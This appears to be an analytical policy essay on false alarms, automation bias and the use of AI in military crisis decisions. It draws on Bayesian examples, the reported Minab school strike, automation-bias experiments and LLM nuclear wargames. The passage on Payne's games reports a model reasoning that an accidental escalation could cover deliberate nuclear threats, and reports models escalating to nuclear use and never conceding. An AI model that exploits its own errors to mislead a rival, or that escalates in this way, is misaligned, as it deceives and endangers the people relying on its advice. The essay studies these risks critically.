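Bayes' rule shows how far an alarm should change an officer's mind. It starts from the prior, which is the probability of an attack before the alarm, and adjusts it for how often the sensor is right and wrong. The following numbers are purely illustrative:

- Prior: there is a 1 in 10,000 chance that an attack is under way.
- Detection rate: the sensor reports 99% of real attacks.
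- False-alarm rate: the sensor reports an attack on 0.1% of the occasions when there is none.

After one alarm, the probability of a real attack is:

*(0.0001 × 0.99) ÷ (0.0001 × 0.99 + 0.9999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.09, or 9%*

This figure is low because attacks are so rare that even an accurate sensor produces more false alarms than real ones. If a real attack is under way on 1,000 out of 10 million occasions, the sensor detects 990 of them. It also raises a false alarm on 9,999 of the 9,999,000 occasions when there is no attack, so only 990 of the 10,989 alarms are real.

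A second sensor that is equally accurate and makes unrelated errors would confirm about 980 of the 990 real attacks but only about 10 of the 9,999 false alarms. When both sensors report an attack, the probability of a real attack is therefore about 99%. When only the first does, the probability falls to about 0.1%. American officers could apply roughly this reasoning in 1979, when NORAD's display showed hundreds of missiles and the satellites and radars showed none.

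Suppose instead that both sensors send their data through one AI model, and that any error comes from the model. If it wrongly reports a launch from the satellite data, it makes the same mistake with the radar data. The second alarm then follows every first alarm, real or false, so it adds no information and the probability of a real launch stays at 9%. An officer who believes the two reports are independent will think it is 99%.

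Even a small overlap can do much of this damage. If the shared model causes one in ten of the false alarms, about 1,000 of them will pass both checks, and another nine will pass by coincidence. Since 980 real attacks also pass, an alarm that passes both checks has about a 49% chance of being real. The United States reportedly already uses AI to combine early-warning data, which need not weaken the check if officers can still see each sensor's own readings.

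### Why the same alarm is more persuasive in a crisis

The table keeps the two sensors as they were and changes only the prior.

| Chance of attack before the alarm | After one alarm | If an independent sensor agrees | If that sensor sees nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 9% | 99% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 99.9% | 1% |
| 1 in 100 | 91% | 99.99% | 9% |

If leaders think there is a 1 in 100 chance of attack, a single alarm raises their estimate to 91%. If a second sensor then gives no alarm, the estimate falls only to 9%, the same as after a single alarm in calmer times. At 9%, a leader might keep forces on alert or even consider using them, although the sensors have performed exactly as before.

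Attacks are more likely in a crisis, so leaders can reasonably raise their prior estimate of the chance of an attack, but the danger is that they may raise it because of their own fears. From 1981, the main objective of the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, was "not to miss" Western preparations for a nuclear strike, according to a speech published by the National Security Archive (2018). In 1983, the year of Petrov's alarm, Soviet leaders feared a Western first strike to varying degrees. An officer who shared that fear could have found a warning of five missiles more convincing than Petrov did.

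A crisis can also make false alarms more frequent, because missile tests, exercises and electronic interference may increase. If the false-alarm rate in the bottom row rose from 0.1% to 1%, one alarm would raise the probability to 50% instead of 91%. Officers should then trust each alarm less, but they may not know that the rate has changed.

### The strike on the school in Minab

Officers who receive a missile warning can wait for another sensor to confirm or contradict it, but planners choosing a building to bomb have no comparable check unless somebody looks at the site again. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran.

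By March, the US military had preliminarily found that it was responsible for the strike, according to two officials cited in The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026). The Washington Post (2026) reported that the probable cause was an intelligence error about the target. The Trump administration had at first blamed Iran. The Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026) noted that in July the administration still had not directly accepted responsibility or formally released the Pentagon's findings.

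Officials familiar with the Pentagon's internal inquiry later described its findings to Bloomberg anonymously. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* relays their account that two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the school and killed 123 children. Other death tolls, some including adults, range from more than 150 to at least 175.

Strong evidence indicates that the target information was out of date. The school stood on land that had once belonged to a military compound. i24NEWS's Arabic-language report *كيف قُصفت مدرسة في إيران؟* says satellite images showed that walls separated the two by 2017, and that images from 2018 showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch. An intelligence analyst noted the changes in 2019. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* reports that the note went into a system not connected to the main targeting database, so it never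 reached the people preparing the strike.

The officials also said the people who might have caught the error were under pressure. The military struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. US Central Command, which ran the campaign, had cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one, according to i24NEWS. Nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams reviewed the Minab site, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*, which draws on the same account.

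The role of AI is less certain. Senior officials cited in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) said the Pentagon used Palantir's Maven Smart System, a decision-support system, to identify priority targets in Iran and help choose weapons for them. Their account describes the campaign as a whole and does not establish that Maven selected the school. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported in March that sources blamed people. It noted that the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, whereas the Minab compound was a fixed site the military had already identified.

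The officials who spoke to Bloomberg made a different criticism, that some Central Command staff relied too heavily on Maven because they expected it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Zee News reported that work on target lists that had once taken hours now took minutes. If the officials are right, Maven contributed to the error by making staff feel that the intelligence had been checked. That would be automation bias, which researchers have also studied in experiments.

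Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding deficiencies in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, it added tools to Maven for re-examining old intelligence, and a person familiar with the matter said the tools had already found some anomalies. This suggests that software can help with such checks, but it does not show that Maven was supposed to perform them in February.

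CNN's sources said that the Pentagon's target-development platform had contained repeated alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the software gave no warning, though both accounts could be true if staff dismissed routine reminders while trusting Maven to catch anything serious. Training staff to doubt the software would help with overreliance, but if ignored warnings were the bigger problem, the remedy is a rule that stops a strike until someone has checked the intelligence.

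The satellite images and the analyst's note were useful independent evidence, and, according to Reuters reporting cited by Semafor, a search of Iranian business listings would also have turned up the school. Asking more people to review the same database entry would have added little, just as a second alarm from the same faulty model adds little. Outdated information also contributed to the American bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999, long before Maven existed.

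### Luck or safeguards?

Officials who investigated the alarms of 1979 and 1980 were mostly reassured. Hart and Goldwater concluded that "the total system worked properly", because people recognized the information as false and prevented any irreversible reaction. They thought it was prudent to order the bombers' engines started, since the aircraft would have had only minutes to escape a real attack and many further steps separated the order from a nuclear strike. A column in Warrior Maven uses their report to argue that claims of a near miss are "greatly exaggerated", noting that no missile attack conference had ever taken place.

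Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, is much less confident. According to the National Security Archive's summary, he argues that if Soviet missile tests had coincided with one of the alarms, or if relations with Moscow had been more tense, nervous officials might have launched the bombers or done worse. He also thinks the military learned too little, because it blamed a cheap chip or a misplaced tape and overlooked deeper problems in the design of the command system.

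The absence of a disaster cannot settle this argument. If the 147 possible threats were independent and each carried the same chance of catastrophe, a record with no catastrophes would still be compatible, at the 95% confidence level, with a chance of up to about 2% per threat. For the four that reached a threat assessment conference, the same calculation allows a chance of up to 53% each. These are upper limits, not estimates of the real danger, which may have been tiny. Learning more requires examining which checks worked and whether they would have worked under greater strain.

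By that test, the American alarms support the case for safeguards. The direct lines from the sensors were deliberately built in, and they quickly exposed the false attack both times. The Soviet alarm of 1983 better supports Sagan, because so much depended on one officer's idea of what a real attack would look like. In 1995, the safeguard of advance notice failed because the notice went astray, but radar tracking of the rocket worked. None of these cases tested the safeguards during a war between nuclear powers.

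The evidence on learning is mixed too. In March 1980, NORAD's commander reported that "stringent safeguards" would prevent another alarm like November's. They may have prevented that fault from recurring, but the chip produced false attack warnings less than three months later. NORAD had learned something, since it did not launch fighters in June as it had in November. But in 1985, GAO found that false events "have not stopped", even though NORAD had addressed the earlier problems.

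Better safeguards against false alarms can increase the risk that officers will miss a real attack. An officer who has just dismissed a false report of 200 missiles may be slow to believe the next report. Hart and Goldwater noticed an "air of confusion" after staff had decided that the data of 3 June were wrong, and they asked whether those officers could have recognised a real attack if stray data had come first.

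## How people and AI models judge under crisis pressure

An officer who receives an AI warning can trust it too readily because of automation bias. Algorithm aversion can have the opposite effect, leading the officer to reject the warning and rely on their own judgment even when the evidence favours the machine.

Automation bias can lead a person to act on a system's bad advice (an error of commission) or fail to act because the system raised no alert (an error of omission). The overreliance on Maven that officials described after the Minab strike would be an error of omission.

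### How people respond to AI advice

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested how readily people change their minds after receiving advice from a machine. The study surveyed 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom. Participants looked at pictures of aircraft and decided whether each belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's.

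After five practice rounds with feedback, each person completed ten rounds with only 7 or 10 seconds per aircraft and some of its features hidden. In most rounds, an AI algorithm or a human analyst then recommended an answer, and participants could change their answer. The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing, and randomly varied whether the advice was right.

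Horowitz and Kahn measured AI background by combining people's knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it. Those with the least background switched their answers after AI advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to beginners' overconfidence, in which people who know a little about AI trust it too much, while people who know more also know its limits. Participants who had got every practice round right switched after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who had got none right.

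Some of the advice was correct, so a switch was not necessarily a mistake. The curve measures how much people relied on AI rather than how often it misled them. The figure for the most knowledgeable group is also less certain than it looks, because only 25 of the roughly 9,000 participants answered both knowledge questions correctly.

Trained officers might be less likely than the public to follow wrong advice from an AI. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check each aircraft against a guide, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of cases and the comparison group in 9.0%. Those percentages include rounds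 in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the cadets had about an 8% chance of following it and the comparison group about 18%, according to the paper's statistical model.

The cadets also switched nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, while the public barely responded to that information. Military training may explain these differences, but the study cannot establish that, because West Point selects its students and the public took the test three years earlier. The study also could not detect errors of omission, since participants always answered before seeing any advice.

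Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of cases, which is probably too high and would make algorithm aversion far more common than automation bias. The paper describes these as cases in which the AI contradicted the participant, but the analysis seems to include nearly every round with AI advice, even those in which the participant already agreed with the AI. If 702 people each completed five easier rounds and received AI advice in four-ninths of them, there would be 1,560 rounds with advice, and the analysis includes 1,592. For the cadets, the same calculation gives 524, and the analysis includes 516. Participants who kept a correct answer that matched the AI's did not reject its advice. The finding about wrong advice is more reliable because it counts only people who changed their answers.

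Both experiments may understate automation bias in the field. The automated advice in them was wrong about half the time, and a military would be unlikely to buy a system that inaccurate. Users have little reason to keep checking a system that is nearly always right, and Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate.

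### The USS Vincennes

Telling people to trust machines less would not solve the problem. On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system showed the airliner climbing, but the crew believed it was descending towards them. Kahn and colleagues also say that Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, and that the crew rejected this identification under extreme stress.

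People were in control throughout, so a rule requiring human control would not have saved the airliner. It is less clear that the crew distrusted the Aegis computer. Someone under stress can misread a correct display, or believe a colleague who has misread it, without deciding that the machine is wrong. Greater trust in Aegis would correct distrust, but the remedy for misreading is a clearer display and a second person to read it aloud.

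Unlike the Vincennes crew, who overruled the machine, the operators in the Patriot accidents of 2003 followed it, and three people died. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to an error in an automated aid and partly to an organisation that relied on the automatic settings by default. Someone who had studied only the Patriot would want operators to overrule the machine more often, which was the Vincennes crew's mistake.

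Whether an officer should side with the machine depends on how accurate it is in the conditions at hand. Suppose an officer identifies 80% of aircraft correctly, a system identifies 95%, and their errors are unrelated. When they disagree about whether an aircraft is friendly or hostile, the probability that the system is right is:

*(0.95 × 0.20) ÷ (0.95 × 0.20 + 0.05 × 0.80) ≈ 0.83, or 83%*

If jamming or an unfamiliar type of aircraft cuts the system's accuracy to 60%, the probability falls to 27%. The officer should then usually overrule the system, even though trusting it was justified a moment earlier. In a crisis, the officer may be unable to tell that its accuracy has dropped.

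### Language models in simulated crises

Software that identifies aircraft gives a short answer, which an officer can compare with a picture. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can recommend a whole course of action and give fluent reasons for it. Erskine and Miller worry that leaders will mistake this fluency for careful deliberation and defer to the models more readily. Researchers have used wargames to study what the models would recommend.

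In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, make military and foreign policy decisions for rival nations while another model described the consequences. The models chose peaceful actions more often than escalatory ones, but all five escalated somewhat at the start, and most of them occasionally chose violent or even nuclear action. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), Xu and colleagues obtained similar results in 2025 with 12 newer models.

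Those results do not show whether people would have done any better. *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with 107 national security experts, who played in 21 teams. In the game, an American carrier group faces Chinese militia boats near Taiwan, and the players advise the president on when to fire and how to use a new AI-enabled weapon. The weapon then malfunctions and kills Chinese militia members, and the players plan what to do next.

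GPT-3.5 chose 13 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, and GPT-4 did so for 8. Before the malfunction, the models chose to escalate more often than the experts, but afterwards there was no clear pattern. GPT-3.5 more often chose to fire on Chinese vessels and to let the weapon fire automatically, while GPT-4 more often chose defensive positions, intelligence gathering and cyber operations.

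The briefing sometimes listed the president's priorities, which were to protect American service members, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalating the crisis, in that order. GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often with this list than without it. The model may have given so much weight to the first two priorities that the third had little effect.

The models were also poor substitutes for a committee. When they simulated a discussion among advisers, the advisers made short statements and rarely disagreed, even when the researchers told the models that the advisers must debate. Lamparth and colleagues call this a "farcical harmony". Describing the advisers as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change the decisions.

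George Mason University ran a modified version of the same Stanford wargame in December 2023. *Artificial Instinct* (Jaffer and Jones, 2024) describes how GPT-4 played an entire committee of the US National Security Council while a human committee handled the same crisis separately. The human committee threatened force, launched cyber operations and escorted ships through a Chinese blockade. The AI committee favoured diplomacy and defensive measures. The people playing China backed down against the human committee, but against the AI committee they attacked Kinmen and Matsu, two Taiwanese-controlled island groups near the Chinese coast.

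A single game cannot show that the AI's caution invited the attack. Americans played the China team, and the organisers had not fully separated that team from the human committee's discussions. The result is still a reason not to judge a model's advice by how peaceful it sounds, because the outcome also depends on how the rival interprets it.

GPT-4 was more clearly useful as a source of ideas. It proposed evacuation plans, humanitarian aid and a public communications campaign, none of which the human committee had considered. Committee members said afterwards that they would often have adopted such suggestions. But GPT-4 also did not answer some of the questions, which would be a serious fault in a real crisis.

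### Payne's nuclear crisis games

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran 21 games between AI models, drawn from GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In each game, two players led fictional nuclear powers loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played itself once. Every turn, each player assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

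In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield. In 76%, at least one side threatened a strategic nuclear attack, which would hit the enemy's homeland. A side reached all-out nuclear war three times. No model chose any of the eight actions that conceded something to the opponent, even when losing.

Nine games had no explicit deadline, and twelve told the models that time would run out. GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in the two groups.

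| GPT-5.2 | No deadline | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Wins against other models | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 |
| Games in which it used tactical nuclear weapons | 17% | 100% |
| Typical (median) peak escalation, on a scale up to 1,000 | 175 | 900 |

The change in its results is unlikely to be luck. If its six wins had fallen at random among the 12 games, all six would have landed in the eight deadline games only about 3% of the time. But Payne acknowledges that the deadline games also had different storylines, so the deadline may not be the whole cause. Running the same crisis with and without a deadline would be a cleaner test. Deadlines also didn't affect every model the same way, since Claude's peak escalation was about as high without a deadline as with one.

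Payne also built accidents into the games. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, the simulation had a 5% to 15% chance of replacing it with one that was one to three steps more extreme. Only the side responsible knew that this was an accident. Two of the three all-out wars began this way, after GPT-5.2 had chosen extreme but lesser actions, and Gemini chose the third deliberately.

Some models planned to exploit their own accidents. In one of Payne's examples, Claude reasoned that an accidental escalation might provide cover for deliberate nuclear threats, because the opponent would see both as parts of one strategy. A government that followed such advice would lose its best chance to explain the mistake.

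### What the wargames can show

The rate of nuclear use in Payne's games depends heavily on the rules. Each turn, the side that took the more escalatory action generally gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game outright. Nuclear combat wore down both sides' forces, but the victory conditions did not count civilian deaths. Some scenarios also included a warning that the model's opportunity might not come again. A human player trying to win might also have used nuclear weapons.

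The rules do not explain everything, because when GPT-5.2 played a copy of itself for 40 turns under the same scoring, neither side went beyond nuclear signalling (alerts and similar displays).

Small changes in wording can also alter the results. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) cites earlier research in which rewording a crisis prompt, or running it again, changed the models' decisions. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), Touchent reduced the crisis to a single choice. The model advises a country that has already armed its nuclear weapons against a rival that has none, and picks a level of pressure from 0 to 10, where 10 is a launch. In the same scenario, some models recommended a launch far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. A leader who received only one of those answers would not know that changing the language could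 change the advice.

The *Benchmark* tries to measure this instability by repeating runs, shuffling the order of the answers and adding framing sentences to otherwise identical scenarios. Payne's 21 games are too few to measure it, and he says they cannot support firm statistical conclusions on every point. The models also go out of date quickly, so a result for GPT-4 or GPT-5.2 may not hold for its successor, although the studies by Rivera, Xu and Payne found some escalation in several generations of models.

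Payne suggests that intense fear helped to restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962 and that models may lack anything equivalent. Comparing a model with the experts who played through a tabletop scenario cannot show how the model would differ from a frightened president, because nobody in a wargame faces real consequences.

None of these experiments tested what senior officials do when a language model recommends an escalatory step, and this is the biggest gap in the evidence. Payne's models acted as national leaders, a role he says nobody proposes to give them. In the George Mason game, the AI committee's recommendations took effect without a human leader to accept or reject them. Horowitz and Kahn left people in charge, but those people were identifying aircraft rather than managing a nuclear crisis.

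Commentators have sometimes claimed more than the games can support. *The Algorithm and the Bomb*, by Nazir and Imtiaz, says that Payne's simulation "proved that AI systems do not observe the nuclear taboo", the norm against using nuclear weapons, but twenty-one games under rules that reward escalation cannot prove that. Payne also simplified earlier work when he wrote that Lamparth's models were significantly more aggressive than the experts. The original study found broad agreement and no clear pattern after the malfunction.

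There is good evidence that a model that seems restrained in one setting may not be restrained in another. Testing can reveal such changes but cannot rule them out. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* argues that there is currently no way to verify whether an advanced model will make decisions that lead to catastrophic escalation.

### Using AI advice in a crisis committee

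A crisis committee can limit automation bias by recording its own assessment before it sees the AI's. Its members can then tell when the AI's assessment has changed their minds and ask what evidence justified the change. But people may become attached to their first answer, so when the two assessments disagree, someone should recheck the underlying data, such as the altitude readings or the date of a satellite image. The committee should not simply choose between the person and the machine, since that approach failed on the Vincennes.

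The committee also needs to know how accurate the system has been in similar conditions. The West Point cadets made some use of this information, even though they received only a one-line description. If nobody has tested the system against jamming or during a real alert, its designers should say so. A written explanation from the system is a weaker safeguard. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which independent verification reduced automation bias, while explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust.

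Language models are better suited to adding to the committee's options than to choosing among them. Officials should ask for options that concede something, since Payne's models never chose one. Officials should not treat a simulated debate as real dissent, because the simulated advisers are likely to agree with one another.

Staff can also put the same question to a model several times, in different words, with and without mentioning the deadline. If the recommendation changes, it depends on how the question was asked, and the committee should give it little weight. A consistent answer is less informative, because a model can repeat the same error.

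These checks take time. In a missile attack, a president with seven minutes to decide cannot wait while staff reword a prompt, so staff would have to finish any testing long before the alarm. Until they do, the president would be better off with the sensor readings alone. After a drone collision or a cyber intrusion, leaders may have hours or days, so a committee could run all of these checks before recommending a response.

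## Deliberate delay: when waiting helps and when it costs

Leaders can run such checks only if they wait for the results before acting. Deliberate delay is a pause for that purpose. A slow response caused by confused officials or broken telephones does not count, because nobody is using the time to check anything.

### Four forms of delay

Delay can come from the way a state arranges its forces, from a rule about evidence, from a clock or from limits on software.

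| Form | How it works | When the pause ends | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force posture | Submarines, mobile launchers and backup communications let a state retaliate after an attack, so it need not fire early | When leaders choose | Takes years and a great deal of money to build |
| Required second source | Officers may not act until an independent source confirms the warning | When the evidence arrives | The second source may share the first one's error, or may never report |
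| Timed hold | Leaders rule out a particular step, such as a retaliatory strike, for a fixed period | When the time runs out | The period may be too short for investigators or too long for the forces at risk |
| Speed limit on automated responses | Software may take only a few actions, or only mild ones, until a person approves more | When a person approves | A rival's software may not slow down |

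In 1980 the United States required a second source when it ordered that NORAD's data be compared with the sensors' own. A timed hold suits incidents in which officials do not yet know what evidence to look for. After a collision between two naval drones, for example, a government might rule out strikes for 24 hours while it recovers the wreckage and questions the supervising crew.

Speed limits matter most in cyber defence, where software can respond before anyone has read the alert. A program might block an intruder at once but need a person's permission to enter the intruder's own network. In *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*, Kimball (2026) proposes technical talks on a stricter measure, automated "firebreaks" in command systems that would disallow AI-enabled actions leading to nuclear escalation.

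Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association in Washington, also wants nuclear states to move away from postures that call for prompt retaliation. In *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, Jiang (2026), an associate professor at Fudan University in Shanghai, reports that some Chinese experts believe a promise of no first use simplifies nuclear command and relieves the time pressure on leaders. The promise does remove any need to hurry into a first strike, but it gives no extra time to a state that plans to launch on warning. Jiang adds that deterrence will keep working as long as a state can reliably strike back after an attack. That ability gives leaders more time than a no-first-use promise does.

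### The condition for waiting

Waiting helps if the warning is false and costs something if it is true. A leader who wants to keep the expected harm as low as possible should wait when:

*(1 − p) · q · H > p · L*

- *p* is the chance that the warning is true.
- *q* is the chance that waiting exposes the error if the warning is false.
- *H* is the harm of acting on a false warning.
- *L* is the loss from waiting if the warning is true.

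The left side is the expected benefit of waiting. The warning is false with probability 1 − p, in which case the pause exposes the error with probability q and prevents the harm H. If the pause does not expose the error, the leader acts on the false warning later, and waiting has no benefit. The right side is the expected loss from waiting.

Suppose waiting has an even chance of exposing an error, so q is 0.5. If p is 0.2, the expected benefit of waiting is 0.8 × 0.5 × H, or 0.4H, and the expected loss is 0.2L, so the leader should wait if H is more than half of L. If p is 0.9, the expected benefit falls to 0.05H and the expected loss rises to 0.9L, so the leader should wait only if H is more than 18 times L.

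L covers only the damage that an immediate response would have prevented, which may be a small part of the damage from a real attack, so it is easy to overestimate. Launching American missiles would not stop Russian warheads already in flight, and the people beneath them would die whether or not the president launched. The main loss from waiting would be the silo missiles that the warheads destroyed and what those missiles could have done, such as destroy Russian weapons held back for a second strike.

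Survivable forces reduce that loss. The table sets H at 100 and compares a state that would lose much of its ability to retaliate (L = 20) with one that would lose little (L = 2). All values are illustrative.

| | Warning 20% likely to be true | Warning 90% likely to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Expected benefit of waiting | 40 | 5 |
| Expected cost with vulnerable forces | 4 | 18 |
| Expected cost with survivable forces | 0.4 | 1.8 |

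Only the state with vulnerable forces and a very credible warning does better by acting at once. With these numbers, the state with vulnerable forces should stop waiting when the chance of a real attack passes about 71%, and the state with survivable forces when it passes about 96%.

q depends on what new evidence could arrive during the pause. A president who waits for the ground radars has a good chance of learning that a satellite warning was false. But if both sets of data pass through the same faulty AI model, q is close to zero. For a leader who can wait until the warheads are due to land, q is almost 1, because no explosions follow a false warning. Survivable forces make it possible to wait that long, so they raise q as well as lowering L.

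Nobody can put reliable figures on H and L for a nuclear war, and a president with seven minutes to decide would not work through a formula. The condition is more useful to planners, who can work out beforehand which steps deserve a pause and what evidence to look for during each one. It also omits the danger that officials will use the extra time to talk themselves out of a true warning, in which case the loss may exceed L.

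### The missile in Przewodów

On 15 November 2022, while Russia was firing dozens of missiles at Ukraine, a missile hit a grain facility in Przewodów, a Polish village a few kilometres from the Ukrainian border, and killed two people. Poland belongs to NATO, whose members have promised to treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all.

The first reports blamed Russia. The Associated Press, citing an unnamed senior American intelligence official, reported that Russian missiles had crossed into Poland. It later withdrew the story. The Polish foreign ministry called the missile Russian-made and summoned Russia's ambassador. Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, described the explosion as a Russian attack on NATO territory.

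Poland put some military units on higher readiness and the allies consulted, but nobody retaliated. Within hours, President Biden said the trajectory made it unlikely that the missile had come from Russia. The next day, NATO's secretary general, Jens Stoltenberg, said that a Ukrainian air-defence missile had probably caused the explosion and that there was no indication of a deliberate attack. He still held Russia ultimately responsible, because Ukraine had been defending itself against the Russian barrage. In 2023, Polish investigators reportedly reached the same conclusion about the missile.

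Someone in Warsaw that evening could reasonably have thought the missile was probably Russian. A deliberate attack on Poland was much less likely, since a Russian missile could have gone astray. In the condition for waiting, p must be the chance that the claim justifying the response is true, and here that claim was that Russia had attacked deliberately. News outlets around the world repeated the Associated Press report, which made its claim look better supported without adding evidence.

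The other terms also favoured waiting. Investigators could reach the crater and examine the fragments, and the allies could compare their tracking data with the wreckage, so q was high. L was low because no further missiles landed in Poland and NATO's forces were in no immediate danger. H could have been a war between nuclear powers.

NATO needed no special rule for this delay, because its 30 members would have had to agree on a collective response. The case is good evidence that a government can hold back for a day without appearing to accept an attack. It is much less useful for planning how to respond to a warning that leaves only minutes, or to a cyber intrusion, which may leave no physical evidence that both sides would accept as proof. There are also no reports that AI was involved in the missile incident.

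### What stock markets do

Stock exchanges already use timed pauses to control automated systems that react to one another. On 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index of large American companies plunged within minutes and was down more than 9% at its lowest point. About $1 trillion in market value disappeared, though most of it soon returned.

*Preventing a flash war*, an article from the University of Pennsylvania's Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, uses this "flash crash" as a model for war between AI systems. A large sale of stock-index futures (contracts on the future value of an index) set off high-frequency trading programs, which rapidly traded the contracts back and forth as prices fell. The article describes these programs as the main cause, but the American regulators' report also stressed the original sale, which an investment firm had made through a program that ignored price and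 time.

The futures market began to recover after the exchange in Chicago automatically stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. The pause was too short for anyone to investigate, but it interrupted the cycle and gave buyers a chance to return.

After the crash of October 1987, exchanges adopted circuit breakers, which halt trading across the whole market when prices fall too far. They did not trigger during the 2010 flash crash, so regulators added breakers for individual stocks. At first, these paused trading in a stock for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes.

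The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law proposes something similar for the battlefield. Governments would agree on an "escalation metric" based on signs such as the number of combatants, the spread of the fighting and the variety of weapons. If the metric rose too quickly, every side's autonomous weapons and decision-support systems would pause or reduce offensive action. Surveillance would continue so that commanders could see what was happening.

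An exchange can stop every buyer and seller at once, and none of them can opt out. The main difficulty, which the article acknowledges, is that nobody can do that to the American and Chinese militaries. If only one side's breaker works, that side stops attacking while the other continues.

The article suggests that a treaty could require the breakers, and cites the organisation that enforces the ban on chemical weapons as a precedent. But inspectors can count and destroy stocks of chemicals, whereas a military could switch software back on after they had left. The two sides would also struggle to agree on the metric, because troop movements and cyber operations are secret and each side would measure them differently, unlike a public share price. And no authority can cancel a missile strike the way exchanges cancelled thousands of trades made at absurd prices in 2010.

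The analogy partly holds. If two automated systems are only reacting to each other, either government can slow the exchange by restraining its own system. Suppose two cyber-defence programs each take ten seconds to answer an intrusion with a slightly stronger one. Together they make 360 responses an hour. If one program must wait ten minutes for a person to approve each response, the total falls to about 12. The delay would not stop a rival that was attacking on purpose, because its program would not be waiting for a reply.

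### Objections to delay

A rival that knows a government will wait may be more willing to attack, so an announced pause could raise p, which the condition for waiting treats as fixed. The size of the increase depends on what an attacker could gain during the pause. An extra hour would help little against submarines that the attacker cannot find, but it could be decisive against aircraft parked at a known base.

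Ships and bases are the hardest case for delay, because an aircraft carrier near Taiwan or an airfield in Japan might survive one salvo of missiles and be lost to the next while officials were still investigating the first. Jiang describes experts who hold a more extreme version of this fear. They believe that AI strongly favours the attacker and that a fast strike could paralyse a country's leadership and leave it unable to retaliate, so the side that waits would lose. A government that accepted this would regard almost any pause as reckless. Jiang therefore wants Washington and Beijing to discuss whether either holds this view.

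A rival could also exploit the pause without starting a war, by making one small intrusion after another, calling each an accident and using each investigation to prepare the next. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law concedes that an aggressor might achieve its aims while staying below the level that triggers a circuit breaker. The Center would adjust the trigger metric to catch subtler aggression and let defenders respond in proportion. It accepts that the defending side might lose some early fights, which it considers better than letting a skirmish become a wider war, though commanders whose crews would bear those losses may well disagree.

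A better answer is to delay retaliation but not self-defence. A ship could shoot down incoming missiles at once, and an airfield could disperse its aircraft, while the government postponed any strike on the rival's ports, launch sites or command centres. President Kennedy similarly held back from retaliating after a missile shot down an American spy plane over Cuba in October 1962. Self-defence keeps L low during the pause because it protects the forces that waiting would otherwise expose.

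Some strikes are partly defence and partly retaliation, such as destroying a launcher that is about to fire again, particularly if the launcher is on the rival's territory. Governments would have to settle such cases in advance. One possible rule would let a ship fire at incoming weapons and at the vessel or aircraft that launched them, but any strike on land would require a hold and then a leader's approval.

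Exempting self-defence also leaves room for serious errors. The crew of the Vincennes believed they were defending their ship, so a hold on retaliation could have limited what happened afterwards but would not have saved anyone on the airliner.

Repeated provocations are easier to deal with than a single surprise. A second or third "accident" of the same kind makes it more likely that the rival is acting on purpose, which weakens the case for another pause. A government's rule can therefore allow a full hold after the first incident and a shorter one after each repetition. Under this rule, the government could still mistake a recurring fault in the rival's software for deliberate action.

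### Pledges of human control

The United States and China have publicly agreed on who should make certain military decisions, but not on how long anyone should wait before making them.

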